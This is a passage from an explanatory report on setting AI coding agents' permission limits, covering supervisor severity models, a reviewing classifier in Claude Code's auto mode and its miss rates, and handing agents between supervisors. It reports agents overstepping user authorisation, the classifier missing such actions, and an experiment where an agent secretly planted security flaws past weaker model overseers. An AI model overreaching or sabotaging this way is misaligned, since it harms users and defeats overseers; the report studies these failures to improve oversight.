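We can't tell how large these effects are from Anthropic's trial with professional testers, because all of the testers knew they were in an evaluation. A company could measure the effects by randomly choosing which weeks contain tests and comparing how supervisors judge ordinary requests in both kinds of week. Detecting a rise in Ben's denial rate from 21% to 27% would take about 800 ordinary decisions from weeks with tests and 800 from weeks without.

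Secret tests could also damage supervisors' trust in the organisation. The organisation can tell them in advance that tests will occur, without saying when, and explain each test soon afterwards. Once Ana learns why the password command was dangerous, she will probably catch the next one. But her earlier approvals remain in the agent's training data, so the agent may keep treating such commands as safe until someone removes or corrects those approvals.

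## Checking an AI model that reviews in the supervisor's place

In many Claude Code sessions, a second AI model now reviews the agent's actions in the supervisor's place. Anthropic calls this *auto mode* and began making it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A reviewing model has its own severity and blind spots, as Ana does, and an agent that learns from the model's decisions will pick them up.

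### How auto mode decides

Auto mode first applies the user's rules, except for allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review. The remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

In the running example, documentation edits would never reach the classifier. By default, the classifier would let the agent install packages that the project already lists as dependencies, and it would block a schema change to a live database or a command that writes a working password to a file. A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the action and what makes it dangerous, but the approval normally covers only one action.

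The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because Anthropic wanted to prevent the agent from talking it into a bad decision. This avoids a weakness of human review, in which several supervisors may rely on the same misleading description. The classifier also doesn't receive the results of commands, so if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

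The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it reasons about the action and decides again. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
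|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In the signal detection model, these figures give a criterion c of 2.4 and a detection d of 5.0 for the first stage alone, and 5.5 and 7.1 for both stages together. So the reasoning makes the classifier much more lenient, but also better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. These values are rough because the sample has only 52 overreaching actions.

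When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Many of the permission decisions a person still makes will therefore come from sessions in which the classifier repeatedly blocked the agent. An analyst shouldn't compare the denial rate in those sessions with the same person's rate from before auto mode.

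### Does auto mode catch more than people do?

Anthropic ran auto mode on the same dangerous commands it had shown to the 1,053 professional testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), while the testers refused 13.6%. Only auto mode stopped 800 of the commands and only the tester stopped six, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all the commands, so the trial alone doesn't show good judgment. But the low rate of false blocks in the earlier test suggests auto mode isn't simply stricter than people.

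The commands in the trial were also clearly dangerous. The 17% miss rate on real overreaching actions is worse, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

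Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and with auto mode, using data from May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default. The sample consisted of sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Actions at least that harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

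This is weaker evidence than the trial. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions it flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Users also chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. And if the grading model misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier, the percentages would leave out that harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

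### One reviewer for every user

Suppose a company has 100 supervisors whose severity varies around the level it wants, with a standard deviation of 1. Some are too strict and others too lenient, so their average will typically be off by only 0.1. If the company replaces them all with one model whose severity comes from the same distribution, severity across the whole company will typically be off by 1.

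A blind spot would spread in the same way. If the model doesn't recognise a command that exposes a password, it will miss that command in every project, and there will be no stricter colleague to refuse it. Ana's and Ben's agents would also learn similar limits, which could be mistaken for agreement between the two supervisors. Companies can give the classifier their own lists of trusted systems, blocked actions and exceptions, but the rest of its instructions are the same for everyone.

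But a model is far easier to test than a person. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, made 110,571 requests to AI models for about $460. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes 299 planted actions, which is more than most supervisors would tolerate but easy to run on a model. If a model judges each request separately, its judgments also aren't affected by its earlier answers or by fatigue.

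However, asking a model about the same action repeatedly shows only how consistent it is. Sunkavalli found that one or two scores per essay were enough for a dependability of 0.80, but dependability measured only a model's agreement with itself. On three of four sets of English essays, even the best model was further from the human marks than a second trained person was. A company should therefore spend its budget on many different anchor actions and ask about each one only a few times.

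Very consistent answers also cause problems for the many-facet Rasch model, which expects some randomness. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) lists this as a limitation of using the Rasch model for AI raters, and suggests using generalizability theory to plan a study and Rasch models to find individual AI models that need correction. A simple alternative for permission decisions is to order the anchors by the task risk estimated from human decisions and find where the AI model switches from approving to denying. If it switches at a risk of −0.5, its severity is about +0.5, because r + s is zero there.

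### What rater models reveal about AI judges

Sunkavalli's study is the most thorough test of AI models as raters. He registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe averaged 189 points below. The models' scores all had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a company choosing a model by correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity.

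On the English essays, two trained people differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the models spanned 15% to 33%. But *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* found that the human raters varied more in severity than the AI raters. The AI raters were less reliable because they disagreed more about particular students. How much AI reviewers differ evidently depends on which ones a company compares.

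Correcting for severity only partly fixed the errors in Sunkavalli's models. With a pass mark of 600, one severe model failed 56% of all the essays even though their human marks were passes. After a correction based on 100 essays with human marks, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. About a quarter of its decisions were still wrong because the correction can't remove its disagreements with the human marks on individual essays.

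All nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested were more inclined to rate comments as hateful than the median person among the 11,143 whose ratings set the scale. (On the study's severity scale, a "severe" rater is one who is reluctant to call a comment hateful.) In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more reluctant to rate comments as hateful.

The models' strictness also depended on details that shouldn't matter. Reversing the order of the questions made the four least capable of the nine models significantly less likely to rate a comment as hateful. All nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. A permission reviewer could have similar quirks, such as treating the same command differently in two programming languages, so its anchors should include pairs that differ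 only in such details.

Models may also have difficulty with different cases than people do. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared how eight people and 17 small models rated 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each group's ratings and used the size of the residuals to measure how hard each case was to judge. The two groups' estimates had a correlation of 0.37 for summary quality but only 0.15 for difficulty.

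Each human difficulty score rests on just eight ratings, so chance could explain part of that low correlation. Chance is less likely to explain the differences between the four qualities. Judging whether a summary's facts matched the article was hard for the models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. Judging the summary's coherence was hard for the models in 35% of cases and for people in 57%.

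### When the reviewing model changes

A human supervisor usually drifts gradually, but a reviewing model can change overnight. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays:

| Change of model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
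| Meta Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They did not all go in the same direction, even within the Claude Sonnet family, so past updates don't help predict the effect of the next one. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' marks would have fallen by 133 points even though their writing was no worse. Sunkavalli used the models through a hosting service, so changes to that service may explain part of the shifts. During the study, the provider also withdrew one of the models from his account.

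He had predicted that such shifts would not change the models' agreement with human marks, but in four of the five cases agreement also changed. Rescoring a fixed set of essays was a more efficient check. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the shifts at least 86% of the time, and the smallest shift required about 100.

Auto mode's reviewer can change. Its classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5. Users can choose another model, and if Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the software may use the one that runs the agent. Some versions of Claude Code also added default blocks. Two developers at the same company could therefore have different reviewers on the same day, so the agent's record should include both the reviewing model and the software version.

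After any such change, the company can rerun its anchor actions and count the answers that differ. Suppose six answers change, all from denial to approval. If the new reviewer were equally strict, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and all six would go the same way about 3% of the time. As with human supervisors, borderline anchors are the most useful.

### From essays to agent actions

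We can't apply any of these severity figures to a model that reviews agent actions. In Sunkavalli's study, a model's severity shifted by up to 0.84 standard deviations of the human marks between the Brazilian and the English essays. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted it by up to 0.79 on the same essays. If severity depends that much on the marking scheme, we can't use essay scores to predict how strict a model will be about shell commands.

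The methods still apply, and an updated model still needs to be treated as a new reviewer. The finding on difficulty may also be relevant, because checking a summary against an article is somewhat like checking an action against the user's instructions, where auto mode's classifier made most of its mistakes. But the models in the summary study had at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones may not share the weakness. In *DelegationBench*, which is closer to the task, Claude Sonnet 5 matched some people's decisions much better than others'.

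### Can a model link supervisors who share no actions?

Suppose again that Ana reviews only package installs and Ben only schema changes, and each denies half. Their own decisions can't show who is stricter. A model that judges both sets of actions could provide the missing link:

Ana's severity − Ben's severity = (Ana − model on installs) − (Ben − model on schema changes)

Each term on the right is a difference in the log-odds of a denial. The model's own severity cancels out only if it is the same for both kinds of action.

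| How the model judges | Denies installs | Denies schema changes | Estimated difference (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity throughout | 27% | 73% | 2 |
| Ana's severity throughout | 50% | 88% | 2 |
| Ana's severity on installs, average on schema changes | 50% | 73% | 1 |
| Copies whoever usually reviews the action | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A model biased towards Ana's strictness does no harm if it applies that strictness to every kind of action. But a model trained on her decisions may copy her closely only on the kinds of action she reviews, which would make her look less strict than she is. A model trained on both supervisors' decisions, without labels showing who made each one, could completely hide the difference in strictness between them.

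For the same reason, auto mode's everyday decisions would be a poor link. The classifier reads each user's messages and standing instructions, so it may be stricter in Ana's project only because she told it to be. The company should instead give a model both sets of actions in the same format, without either supervisor's instructions.

In *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, Uto and Aramaki (2024) tested a language model as the only link between two groups of raters. They divided 1,805 students' essays and 38 raters into two groups that shared no students or raters. After correcting the first group's marks for rater severity, they trained the model to predict those students' ability from their essays. The model then estimated the average and spread of ability in the second group, which put both groups' raters on one scale.

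In one test with fairly similar groups, this reduced the error in the average severity of the second group's raters from 0.52 to 0.07. When the first group's students were much stronger, the error fell only from 0.75 to 0.41. The model had learned mostly from good essays, so it estimated the weaker group's average ability at −0.37 instead of −0.71 and counted some of their low marks as rater severity. A model trained on Ana's low-risk actions could likewise underestimate the risk of Ben's schema changes and make him look stricter than he is.

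The model was more accurate than a link through five shared students in six of the eight ways of dividing the data, and more accurate than a link through ten shared students in five of the eight. It is therefore a reasonable substitute when shared reviews are impossible and the two supervisors' work is similar. If Ana and Ben can review even a few dozen of the same actions, the company should use their disagreements to check the model's estimate before relying on it.

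## Turning the estimates into limits for the agent

A rater model estimates the risk of each kind of action with the supervisors' severity taken out. That isn't enough to set a limit, because someone still has to decide how strict the agent's limits should be. The *reference severity* is the severity an organisation chooses for this purpose. It takes the place of the supervisor's own severity in the formula:

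predicted probability of a denial = 1 / (1 + e^−(r + reference severity))

With a reference severity of 0, the predicted denial rates are 5% for documentation edits, 27% for package installs and 73% for schema changes. Under the earlier 15% rule, the agent would make only documentation edits without asking, whether it worked for Ana or Ben.

### Whose severity to put back

Zero is the average of Ana's and Ben's severity. Researchers who study essay marking often use such an average. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), for example, calculates a "fair average" score for each learner at the mean severity of 12 selected raters. Supervisors are likely to accept an average as fair, but it shifts when the team changes. If two people as lenient as Ben joined and Ana left, the average would fall to −1 and the agent would start installing packages without asking.

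Using the strictest member's severity protects against a lenient team, but the limits then tighten as the team grows. If severity is normally distributed, the strictest of five supervisors is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the strictest of 20 is 1.9 above it. The strictest person overall may also not be the strictest about the failures that matter most. One reviewer in *Reliability of AI Agents* scored the same work 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague but flagged critical failures in only 2.0% of cases, against the colleague's 5.0%. Choosing a separate reference severity for each family of actions is therefore safer.

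A written policy can set the limit directly by naming the riskiest action an agent may take without asking. If that action is correcting a code comment, with an estimated risk of −2, the 15% rule gives a reference severity of about +0.27. The limit stays the same when people join or leave, as long as anchor actions keep the risk scale fixed.

The organisation can also set the agent's limits using the severity of whoever is in charge. For actions that Ana has often judged, her agent then behaves much as if it had learned from her alone. The model still helps with actions that are new to her. If Ana has never reviewed schema changes, the agent can add her severity (+1) to their risk as estimated from other people's decisions (+1) and predict that she would refuse 88% of them.

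| Reference severity | Agent acts unasked if r is below | Actions it takes unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's (−1) | −0.73 | Documentation edits, package installs |
| Average (0) | −1.73 | Documentation edits |
| Ana's, the strictest (+1) | −2.73 | Documentation edits |

The last two rows permit the same actions only because none of the three kinds has a risk between −2.73 and −1.73.

### A threshold based on costs

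The 15% in that rule was arbitrary. To derive a threshold instead, suppose that a wrong action taken without asking is 20 times as bad as an interruption, and that the supervisor would catch every wrong action if asked. If q is the probability that the action is wrong, the expected harm of acting without asking is equivalent to 20q interruptions, while asking causes one. The agent should therefore ask when 20q > 1, which means when q is above 5%. By the same reasoning, the 15% rule implies that a wrong action is only about 6.7 times as bad as an interruption.

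This approach predates today's agents. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could open the calendar, ask first or do nothing. It compared the expected value of each option, given the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the probability thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold set directly still implies some set of values for the outcomes.

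If we count an action as wrong when a supervisor at the reference severity would refuse it, documentation edits just pass the 5% test, at 4.7%. With Ana's severity as the reference, the agent would ask about everything. How heavily we penalize each kind of error matters just as much. *Oversight Has a Capacity* penalizes allowing a forbidden action 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and on its deliberately difficult set of actions, the policy with the lowest penalty was to ask about almost everything. A ratio of 50 to 1 gives a threshold of 2%, which none of the three kinds of action would meet at a reference severity of 0.

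Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns against measuring costs from different baselines. In his example, a table of bank loan costs lists 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. An interruption likewise takes a minute of Ana's time whether she approves or refuses. Counting that minute only when the action was harmless would change the test to 20q > 1 − q and lower the threshold from 5% to 4.8%. That error is tiny, but if a wrong action were only as bad as two interruptions, the threshold would be 33% instead of 50%.

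Supervisors also miss some wrong actions. If Ana catches only a share k of them, asking her is worthwhile when q is above 1/(20k). The testers in Anthropic's trial refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and at that rate the threshold would rise to 37%. Applied literally, the formula gives an agent more freedom because its supervisor is inattentive, when it would be better to find another reviewer.

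Errors can spread, too, when later actions build on earlier ones that nobody checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm per action rise with the share of actions taken without review. In its example, the baseline harm per action is a third of the cost of a review. Reviewing nothing would be the cheapest policy if errors didn't spread, but because they do, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

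Sometimes the agent can find the answer without interrupting anyone, for instance by checking a list of approved packages. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies the choice between searching and asking when a task is unclear. In its example, the best policy is to ask at once if the penalty for asking is 1.5 or less, but only after six failed searches if the penalty is 60.

### A denial is not a harm

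Supervisors refuse some harmless actions and approve some harmful ones, so a 27% chance that a supervisor would refuse an install doesn't mean the install has a 27% chance of doing damage. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for assistants that act on their own initiative, treats a user's acceptance as something to interpret rather than a reward to maximise. An organisation that wants to limit harm needs data on what happened after actions ran, including some that supervisors would have refused. It could run those on disposable copies of the system.

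Suppose those data give the following results:

| Proposed action | Denial rate at reference severity 0 | Share that cause harm | Cost of a harm, in interruptions | Expected cost of not asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation edit | 5% | 0.2% | 5 | 0.01 |
| Package install | 27% | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| Database schema change | 73% | 10% | 500 | 50 |

The agent should ask whenever the last column exceeds 1, so it should ask about installs and schema changes. Applying the 5% threshold to the harm rates would let it install packages without asking, because that threshold assumes every harm is as bad as 20 interruptions.

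In this table, the harm rate rises fairly steadily with task risk, so the organisation could roughly estimate the harm rate for a new kind of action from its task risk. For an action with a risk of 0, halfway between installs and schema changes, the estimate would be about 4% or 5%. It would be wrong where the supervisors share a blind spot, because their decisions would imply a low risk even though harm is common.

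Estimates of each supervisor's strictness help somewhat in judging refused actions that had no trial run, because a refusal from Ben, who is lenient, is stronger evidence of danger than one from Ana.

Another option is to ask supervisors about harm directly. In *VetScore* (2026), veterinary students and practitioners rated the potential harm of claims in answers to animal-health questions. A many-facet Rasch model estimated the claims' potential for harm and the raters' severity on one scale. The raters differed systematically in how they used the rating scale, and a model can correct for such differences. If Ana rated the possible damage separately from her decision, an analyst could see whether she expects more damage than her colleagues or is less willing to accept it. Her ratings would still be opinions, so they can't replace records of actual harm.

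### Allowing for error in the estimates

Suppose the estimated risk of documentation edits is −3 with a standard error of 0.4, which takes about 140 decisions by supervisors of average severity. At a reference severity of 0, the predicted denial rate is 4.7%, just under the 5% threshold. Averaging over the uncertainty in the estimate increases this to 5.1%, because raising the risk changes a small probability more than lowering it by the same amount. The cautious end of the estimate is −2.34, which the true risk has a 5% chance of exceeding, and there the denial rate is 8.8%. The agent should therefore ask under a 5% threshold but can go ahead under the 15% rule.

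Using the cautious end makes sense because an agent that wrongly stops asking no longer collects the answers that could correct it. But more data won't always resolve whether the agent can stop asking. If the true risk is −3, it would take about 19,000 decisions to bring the cautious end below the 5% threshold. For an action that close to the threshold, someone should decide whether the agent needs to ask.

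An action with a low expected loss can also carry a small chance of disaster. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that act on stored information, therefore lets the agent go ahead only if the expected loss is low and the probability of a large loss is below a set limit. An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss worth 900 interruptions has an expected loss of 0.9 interruptions, so it would pass if only expected loss were tested. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of a loss that large would stop it.

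Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust an agent's caution as results come in. Their agent chooses between several actions, one of which is a safe default such as doing nothing. Overseers, which can be people or models, score every option:

adjusted score = agent's own score − λ × penalty

The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from that overseer's score for the default. A constant severity therefore cancels out, because an overseer who marks everything down by the same amount also marks down the default. The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. After each action, it changes as follows:

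new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is between 0 (no harm) and 1, α is the average loss the organisation will tolerate, and η controls the size of the steps. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n actions is at most:

α + ((λ_max − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

Here λ₀ is the starting value, and λ_max is the value at which the agent always chooses the default. If α is 5%, λ_max − λ₀ is 3 and η is 0.3, the limit is 8.7% after 300 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. The limit holds for any sequence of situations, even one an opponent has arranged.

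They also prove how errors in the overseers' scores affect the caution required. If κ is greater than 2σ, the agent avoids all harmful actions once λ reaches B / (κ − 2σ). Here B is the most by which the agent's own score for any action can exceed its score for the default, κ is the smallest penalty that error-free overseers would give a harmful action, and σ is the sum of the overseers' largest possible errors. If B is 1 and κ is 0.5, a λ of 2 is enough with perfect overseers, but with σ = 0.2 it may have to be 10. At σ = 0.25 the guarantee no longer holds. If all the overseers miss the same harm and score the action exactly like the default, the penalty is zero and no value of λ will deter the agent.

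The method also needs someone to report the loss after each action. Random errors in these reports average out over time, but errors in one direction don't. If Ben's reports are always 0.03 too low, the true average loss can stay 0.03 above the target. Severity and blind spots therefore matter more here than random inconsistency.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. An agent wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models reviewed the solutions. When the target was 5%, a planted flaw appeared in 5.0% of the chosen solutions, compared with 55.0% when the agent chose freely. But the agent solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12.0% when it always took the default and 29.0% when it chose freely. Over the 300 problems, the organisation would get about seven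 more solved problems than with the default, and 15 security flaws.

The method met its target, but the target itself may have been poor. The experiment also revealed after each choice whether the solution was flawed, which an organisation would seldom know. Overman and Bayati acknowledge this difficulty and add that controlling a long-run average is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

### Is severity an error or a judgment?

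The case for correcting Ana's severity rests on a principle of Rasch measurement that Sachdeva and Boudol call invariance: a measurement should not depend on who did the rating. On this view, if two identical agents propose the same install, one shouldn't have to ask permission just because it works for Ana. Some would still object that an organisation has no right to make this correction.

The opposing case draws on *perspectivism*, an approach to language research that keeps people's differing judgments instead of merging them into one standard. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on disagreement between annotators. It places the Dawid-Skene model among the methods that assume one true answer and treat disagreement as unreliability. It also reports that stable individual preferences and moral values shape people's judgments, and that majority votes can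 hide minority views. Ana's refusals may likewise express how much risk she is prepared to answer for. If she is accountable for the project, an organisation that corrects for her severity overrules her but still holds her responsible for the outcome.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) want an agent to learn the standards of the specific professional who directs it. They criticise common training methods for fitting models to the preferences of a population.

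Perspectivism allows an agent to discard some of Ana's record. Xu and Jurgens distinguish systematic from random variation, and cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Many of the studies they survey concern questions such as whether a comment is offensive, where the reader's reaction is part of what researchers want to know. How much delay Ana will accept to avoid a 2% chance of theft similarly depends on her, but whether a package steals passwords does not.

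If Ana's agent asks too often, it mainly wastes her time, but if Ben's agent installs a malicious package, it may expose everyone on the company's network. This difference in who is harmed supports a rule that lets supervisors be stricter than the organisation's reference severity but not more lenient. With a reference of 0, Ana's agent would use a severity of +1 and Ben's would use 0.

The organisation should also ask Ana whether she means to refuse half of all installs, when an average colleague would refuse 27%. If she has a reason, the organisation has a good case for keeping her limit, but if the figure surprises her, her past refusals are a weak reason to keep it.

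### Keeping explicit prohibitions

The agent could compromise by obeying a supervisor's explicit prohibitions and correcting only the limits it has inferred. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable structure, in which rules that forbid actions take absolute priority, as they do in Claude Code. If Ana writes "never change the schema", the agent obeys regardless of the reference severity, but it applies the correction if it has only inferred from her refusals that she dislikes installs.

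The protection this gives depends on how many prohibitions people write, and Yan found that they write few. The full experiment had 113 participants in three groups. One group reviewed every action, another wrote standing rules in advance, and in the third a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The table compares how much of the agent's overreach (the seven actions that went beyond the assigned task) each group blocked.

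| Group | People | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Review by a model first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Participants' own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than those who had a model's help. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

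Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", so the rules settled very little. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when the agent asked. Under the compromise, the agent would obey the 16 prohibitions, and nearly everything else would depend on inferred limits.

The few prohibitions were also imprecise, blocking 11 actions that the task required along with 31 overreaching ones. Participants sometimes contradicted their questionnaire answers. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule prompted a participant about an action to which they had earlier answered "never", and in 24 of these they approved it. The data can't show which answer better reflected what they wanted.

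Software may also fail to apply a prohibition. In a separate test, Yan had a language model label tools by what they do, and a "never" rule based on those labels failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

Yan's participants supervised a fictional day with no real stakes, and they had only four broad categories for their rules. Professionals with more specific rules might commit themselves more often. On this evidence, the compromise protects a supervisor's authority where the supervisor has exercised it, but leaves most of the dispute unresolved.

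Yan suggests that the system could use repeated decisions to propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. Ana's agent could calculate a limit at the reference severity and ask, "May I install packages from the approved list without asking?" If she read the question carefully, her answer would make the inferred limit explicit.

### Raising and lowering autonomy in steps

An agent doesn't have to move to a new limit all at once. Weber and Taneja's design, the Digital Apprentice, gives it a separate level of autonomy for each skill:

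| Level | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watches and forms hypotheses | Guides it |
| Sandbox | Drafts work in isolation | Reviews everything |
| Draft | Prepares work for use | Approves it before it has any outside effect |
| Autonomous | Works alone under monitoring | Handles exceptions |

The agent needs only a person's authorisation to leave the observation level. Each later promotion depends on the *correction rate*, the share of recent outputs that a person had to correct. The rate must be lower than it was three review periods earlier and must not exceed a fixed ceiling. If the organisation has a reliable way to score quality, enough of the outputs must also pass that test. A person must then explicitly authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic if the correction rate rises too far or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar, and the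 agent must then meet all the conditions again.

Making autonomy harder to gain than to lose is sensible, but the correction rate has the same weakness as a raw denial rate. If each refusal counts as a correction and the ceiling is 15%, Ben's agent can qualify to install packages alone (12%) and Ana's can't (50%). If Ana's denial rate then fell from 50% to 12% because she was tired, her agent would meet both conditions on the correction rate without having improved. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and recommend occasional planted checks. An organisation with a rater model could also use the predicted rate at its reference severity. With a reference of 0, the predicted rate for installs would stay at 27% as long as their risk didn't change, even if Ana became less attentive.

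The requirement to improve would also prevent an agent that never needed a correction from being promoted, because its correction rate can't fall below zero.

Weber and Taneja's pilot used a language model to judge the quality of written answers to between 40 and 60 prompts per condition. It didn't test promotion or demotion, so it doesn't show how well these rules work. A change of supervisor is worth testing, since a stricter successor could raise the correction rate and trigger a demotion even if the agent's work was as good as before.

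## Handing an agent over to a new supervisor

An agent that has learned its limits from one supervisor will usually have the wrong limits for the next. How the error shows up and how serious it is depend on which supervisor is stricter.

### Ben to Ana, and Ana to Ben

Suppose Ben hands his agent over to Ana, and it still applies the 15% rule to the denial rates it learned from him. It keeps installing packages without asking because Ben refused only 12% of installs, although Ana would refuse half. She receives no requests about installs, so unless she reads the agent's log, she may assume it isn't installing anything. As with drift, a rater model could detect the change from her denials of schema changes, but only if the record shows that a different person is now answering.

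Random audits would also reveal the error, though slowly. Suppose Ben refused 12 of 100 installs, Ana would refuse about half, and the agent adds her answers to Ben's record. The denial rate would rise above 15% after about nine audited installs. If the agent submits 5% of its installs for audit, that would take about 180 installs. The other 171 would go ahead without a request, including about 85 that Ana would have refused.

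When Ana hands over to Ben, the agent keeps asking about installs that he nearly always approves. Ben notices this at once and can write a rule to stop it. Without a rule, the agent may take a long time to adjust. If Ana denied 50 of 100 installs and the agent gives every decision equal weight, it would have to ask Ben about over 1,100 more installs before the overall denial rate fell below 15%.

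Failing to ask Ana about installs, the error that nobody sees, is about 11 times as bad as asking Ben about them. Under the 15% rule, a wrong action is as bad as about 6.7 interruptions. If we count an install as wrong when the new supervisor would refuse it, then for every 100 installs, failing to ask Ana saves 100 interruptions but lets through 50 wrong installs, a net loss of about 233 interruptions. Asking Ben interrupts him 100 times and stops 12 wrong installs, a net loss of about 21. An agent that knows nothing about its new supervisor should therefore start by asking. It shouldn't do so for long, because needless requests about installs could tire Ben and make him less careful about schema changes.

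### What the new supervisor should inherit

Estimates of task risk should carry over to the new supervisor, since they describe the actions. They are most reliable if several supervisors with linked records contributed to them, but Ben's record alone is still useful. His sums r + s are −4 for documentation edits, −2 for installs and 0 for schema changes. The gaps of 2 between these sums should be the same for any supervisor who follows the model. If Ben's successor refuses half of all installs, the sum for installs is 0, so the agent can predict sums of −2 for documentation edits and +2 for schema changes before asking about either.

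By the same reasoning, the agent also keeps Ben's blind spots. If he never recognised commands that expose a password, the agent has learned to underestimate their risk and will continue to do so under every later supervisor. If other people have judged such commands, the organisation should check the agent's estimate against their decisions alone.

The agent shouldn't carry over Ben's severity or the permissions it inferred from his habits. Explicit prohibitions should stay in force until the new supervisor lifts them, because a missing prohibition may cause harm before anyone notices, while an unnecessary one causes a delay that someone will notice. Explicit permissions are harder to classify. A carefully written rule about approved packages deserves more weight than a hurried click on "don't ask again", but both reflect one person's tolerance for risk. The agent should present them to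 the new supervisor as proposals to confirm.

| What the agent has learned or received | Where it came from | At the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Installs are riskier than documentation edits | Several supervisors' decisions | Keep |
| Never change the live database | Ben's written rule | Keep until the new supervisor lifts it |
| May correct code comments without asking | Company policy | Keep |
| May install packages from the approved list | Ben's written rule | Ask the new supervisor to confirm |
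| May install any package | Ben's usual approvals | Withdraw |

Software doesn't always store the risk of a task separately from the supervisor's habits. For example, unless someone resets Hedwig's weights, a developer who takes over a repository could inherit weights that reflect both the risk of the work and the previous developer's leniency.

### Ten anchor actions for Cho

Suppose Cho replaces Ben and the organisation has never measured her severity. Before she judges anything, the best guess comes from the other supervisors. If their severities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the agent can use that distribution as its starting estimate, or *prior*. Cho then judges ten anchor installs (r = −1) and denies six.

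Her answers alone would put her severity at ln(6/4) + 1 = 1.4. The prior pulls this towards 0, because an unusually strict run of ten answers is partly luck. With this prior, the most probable severity s is the value at which:

observed denials − expected denials = s

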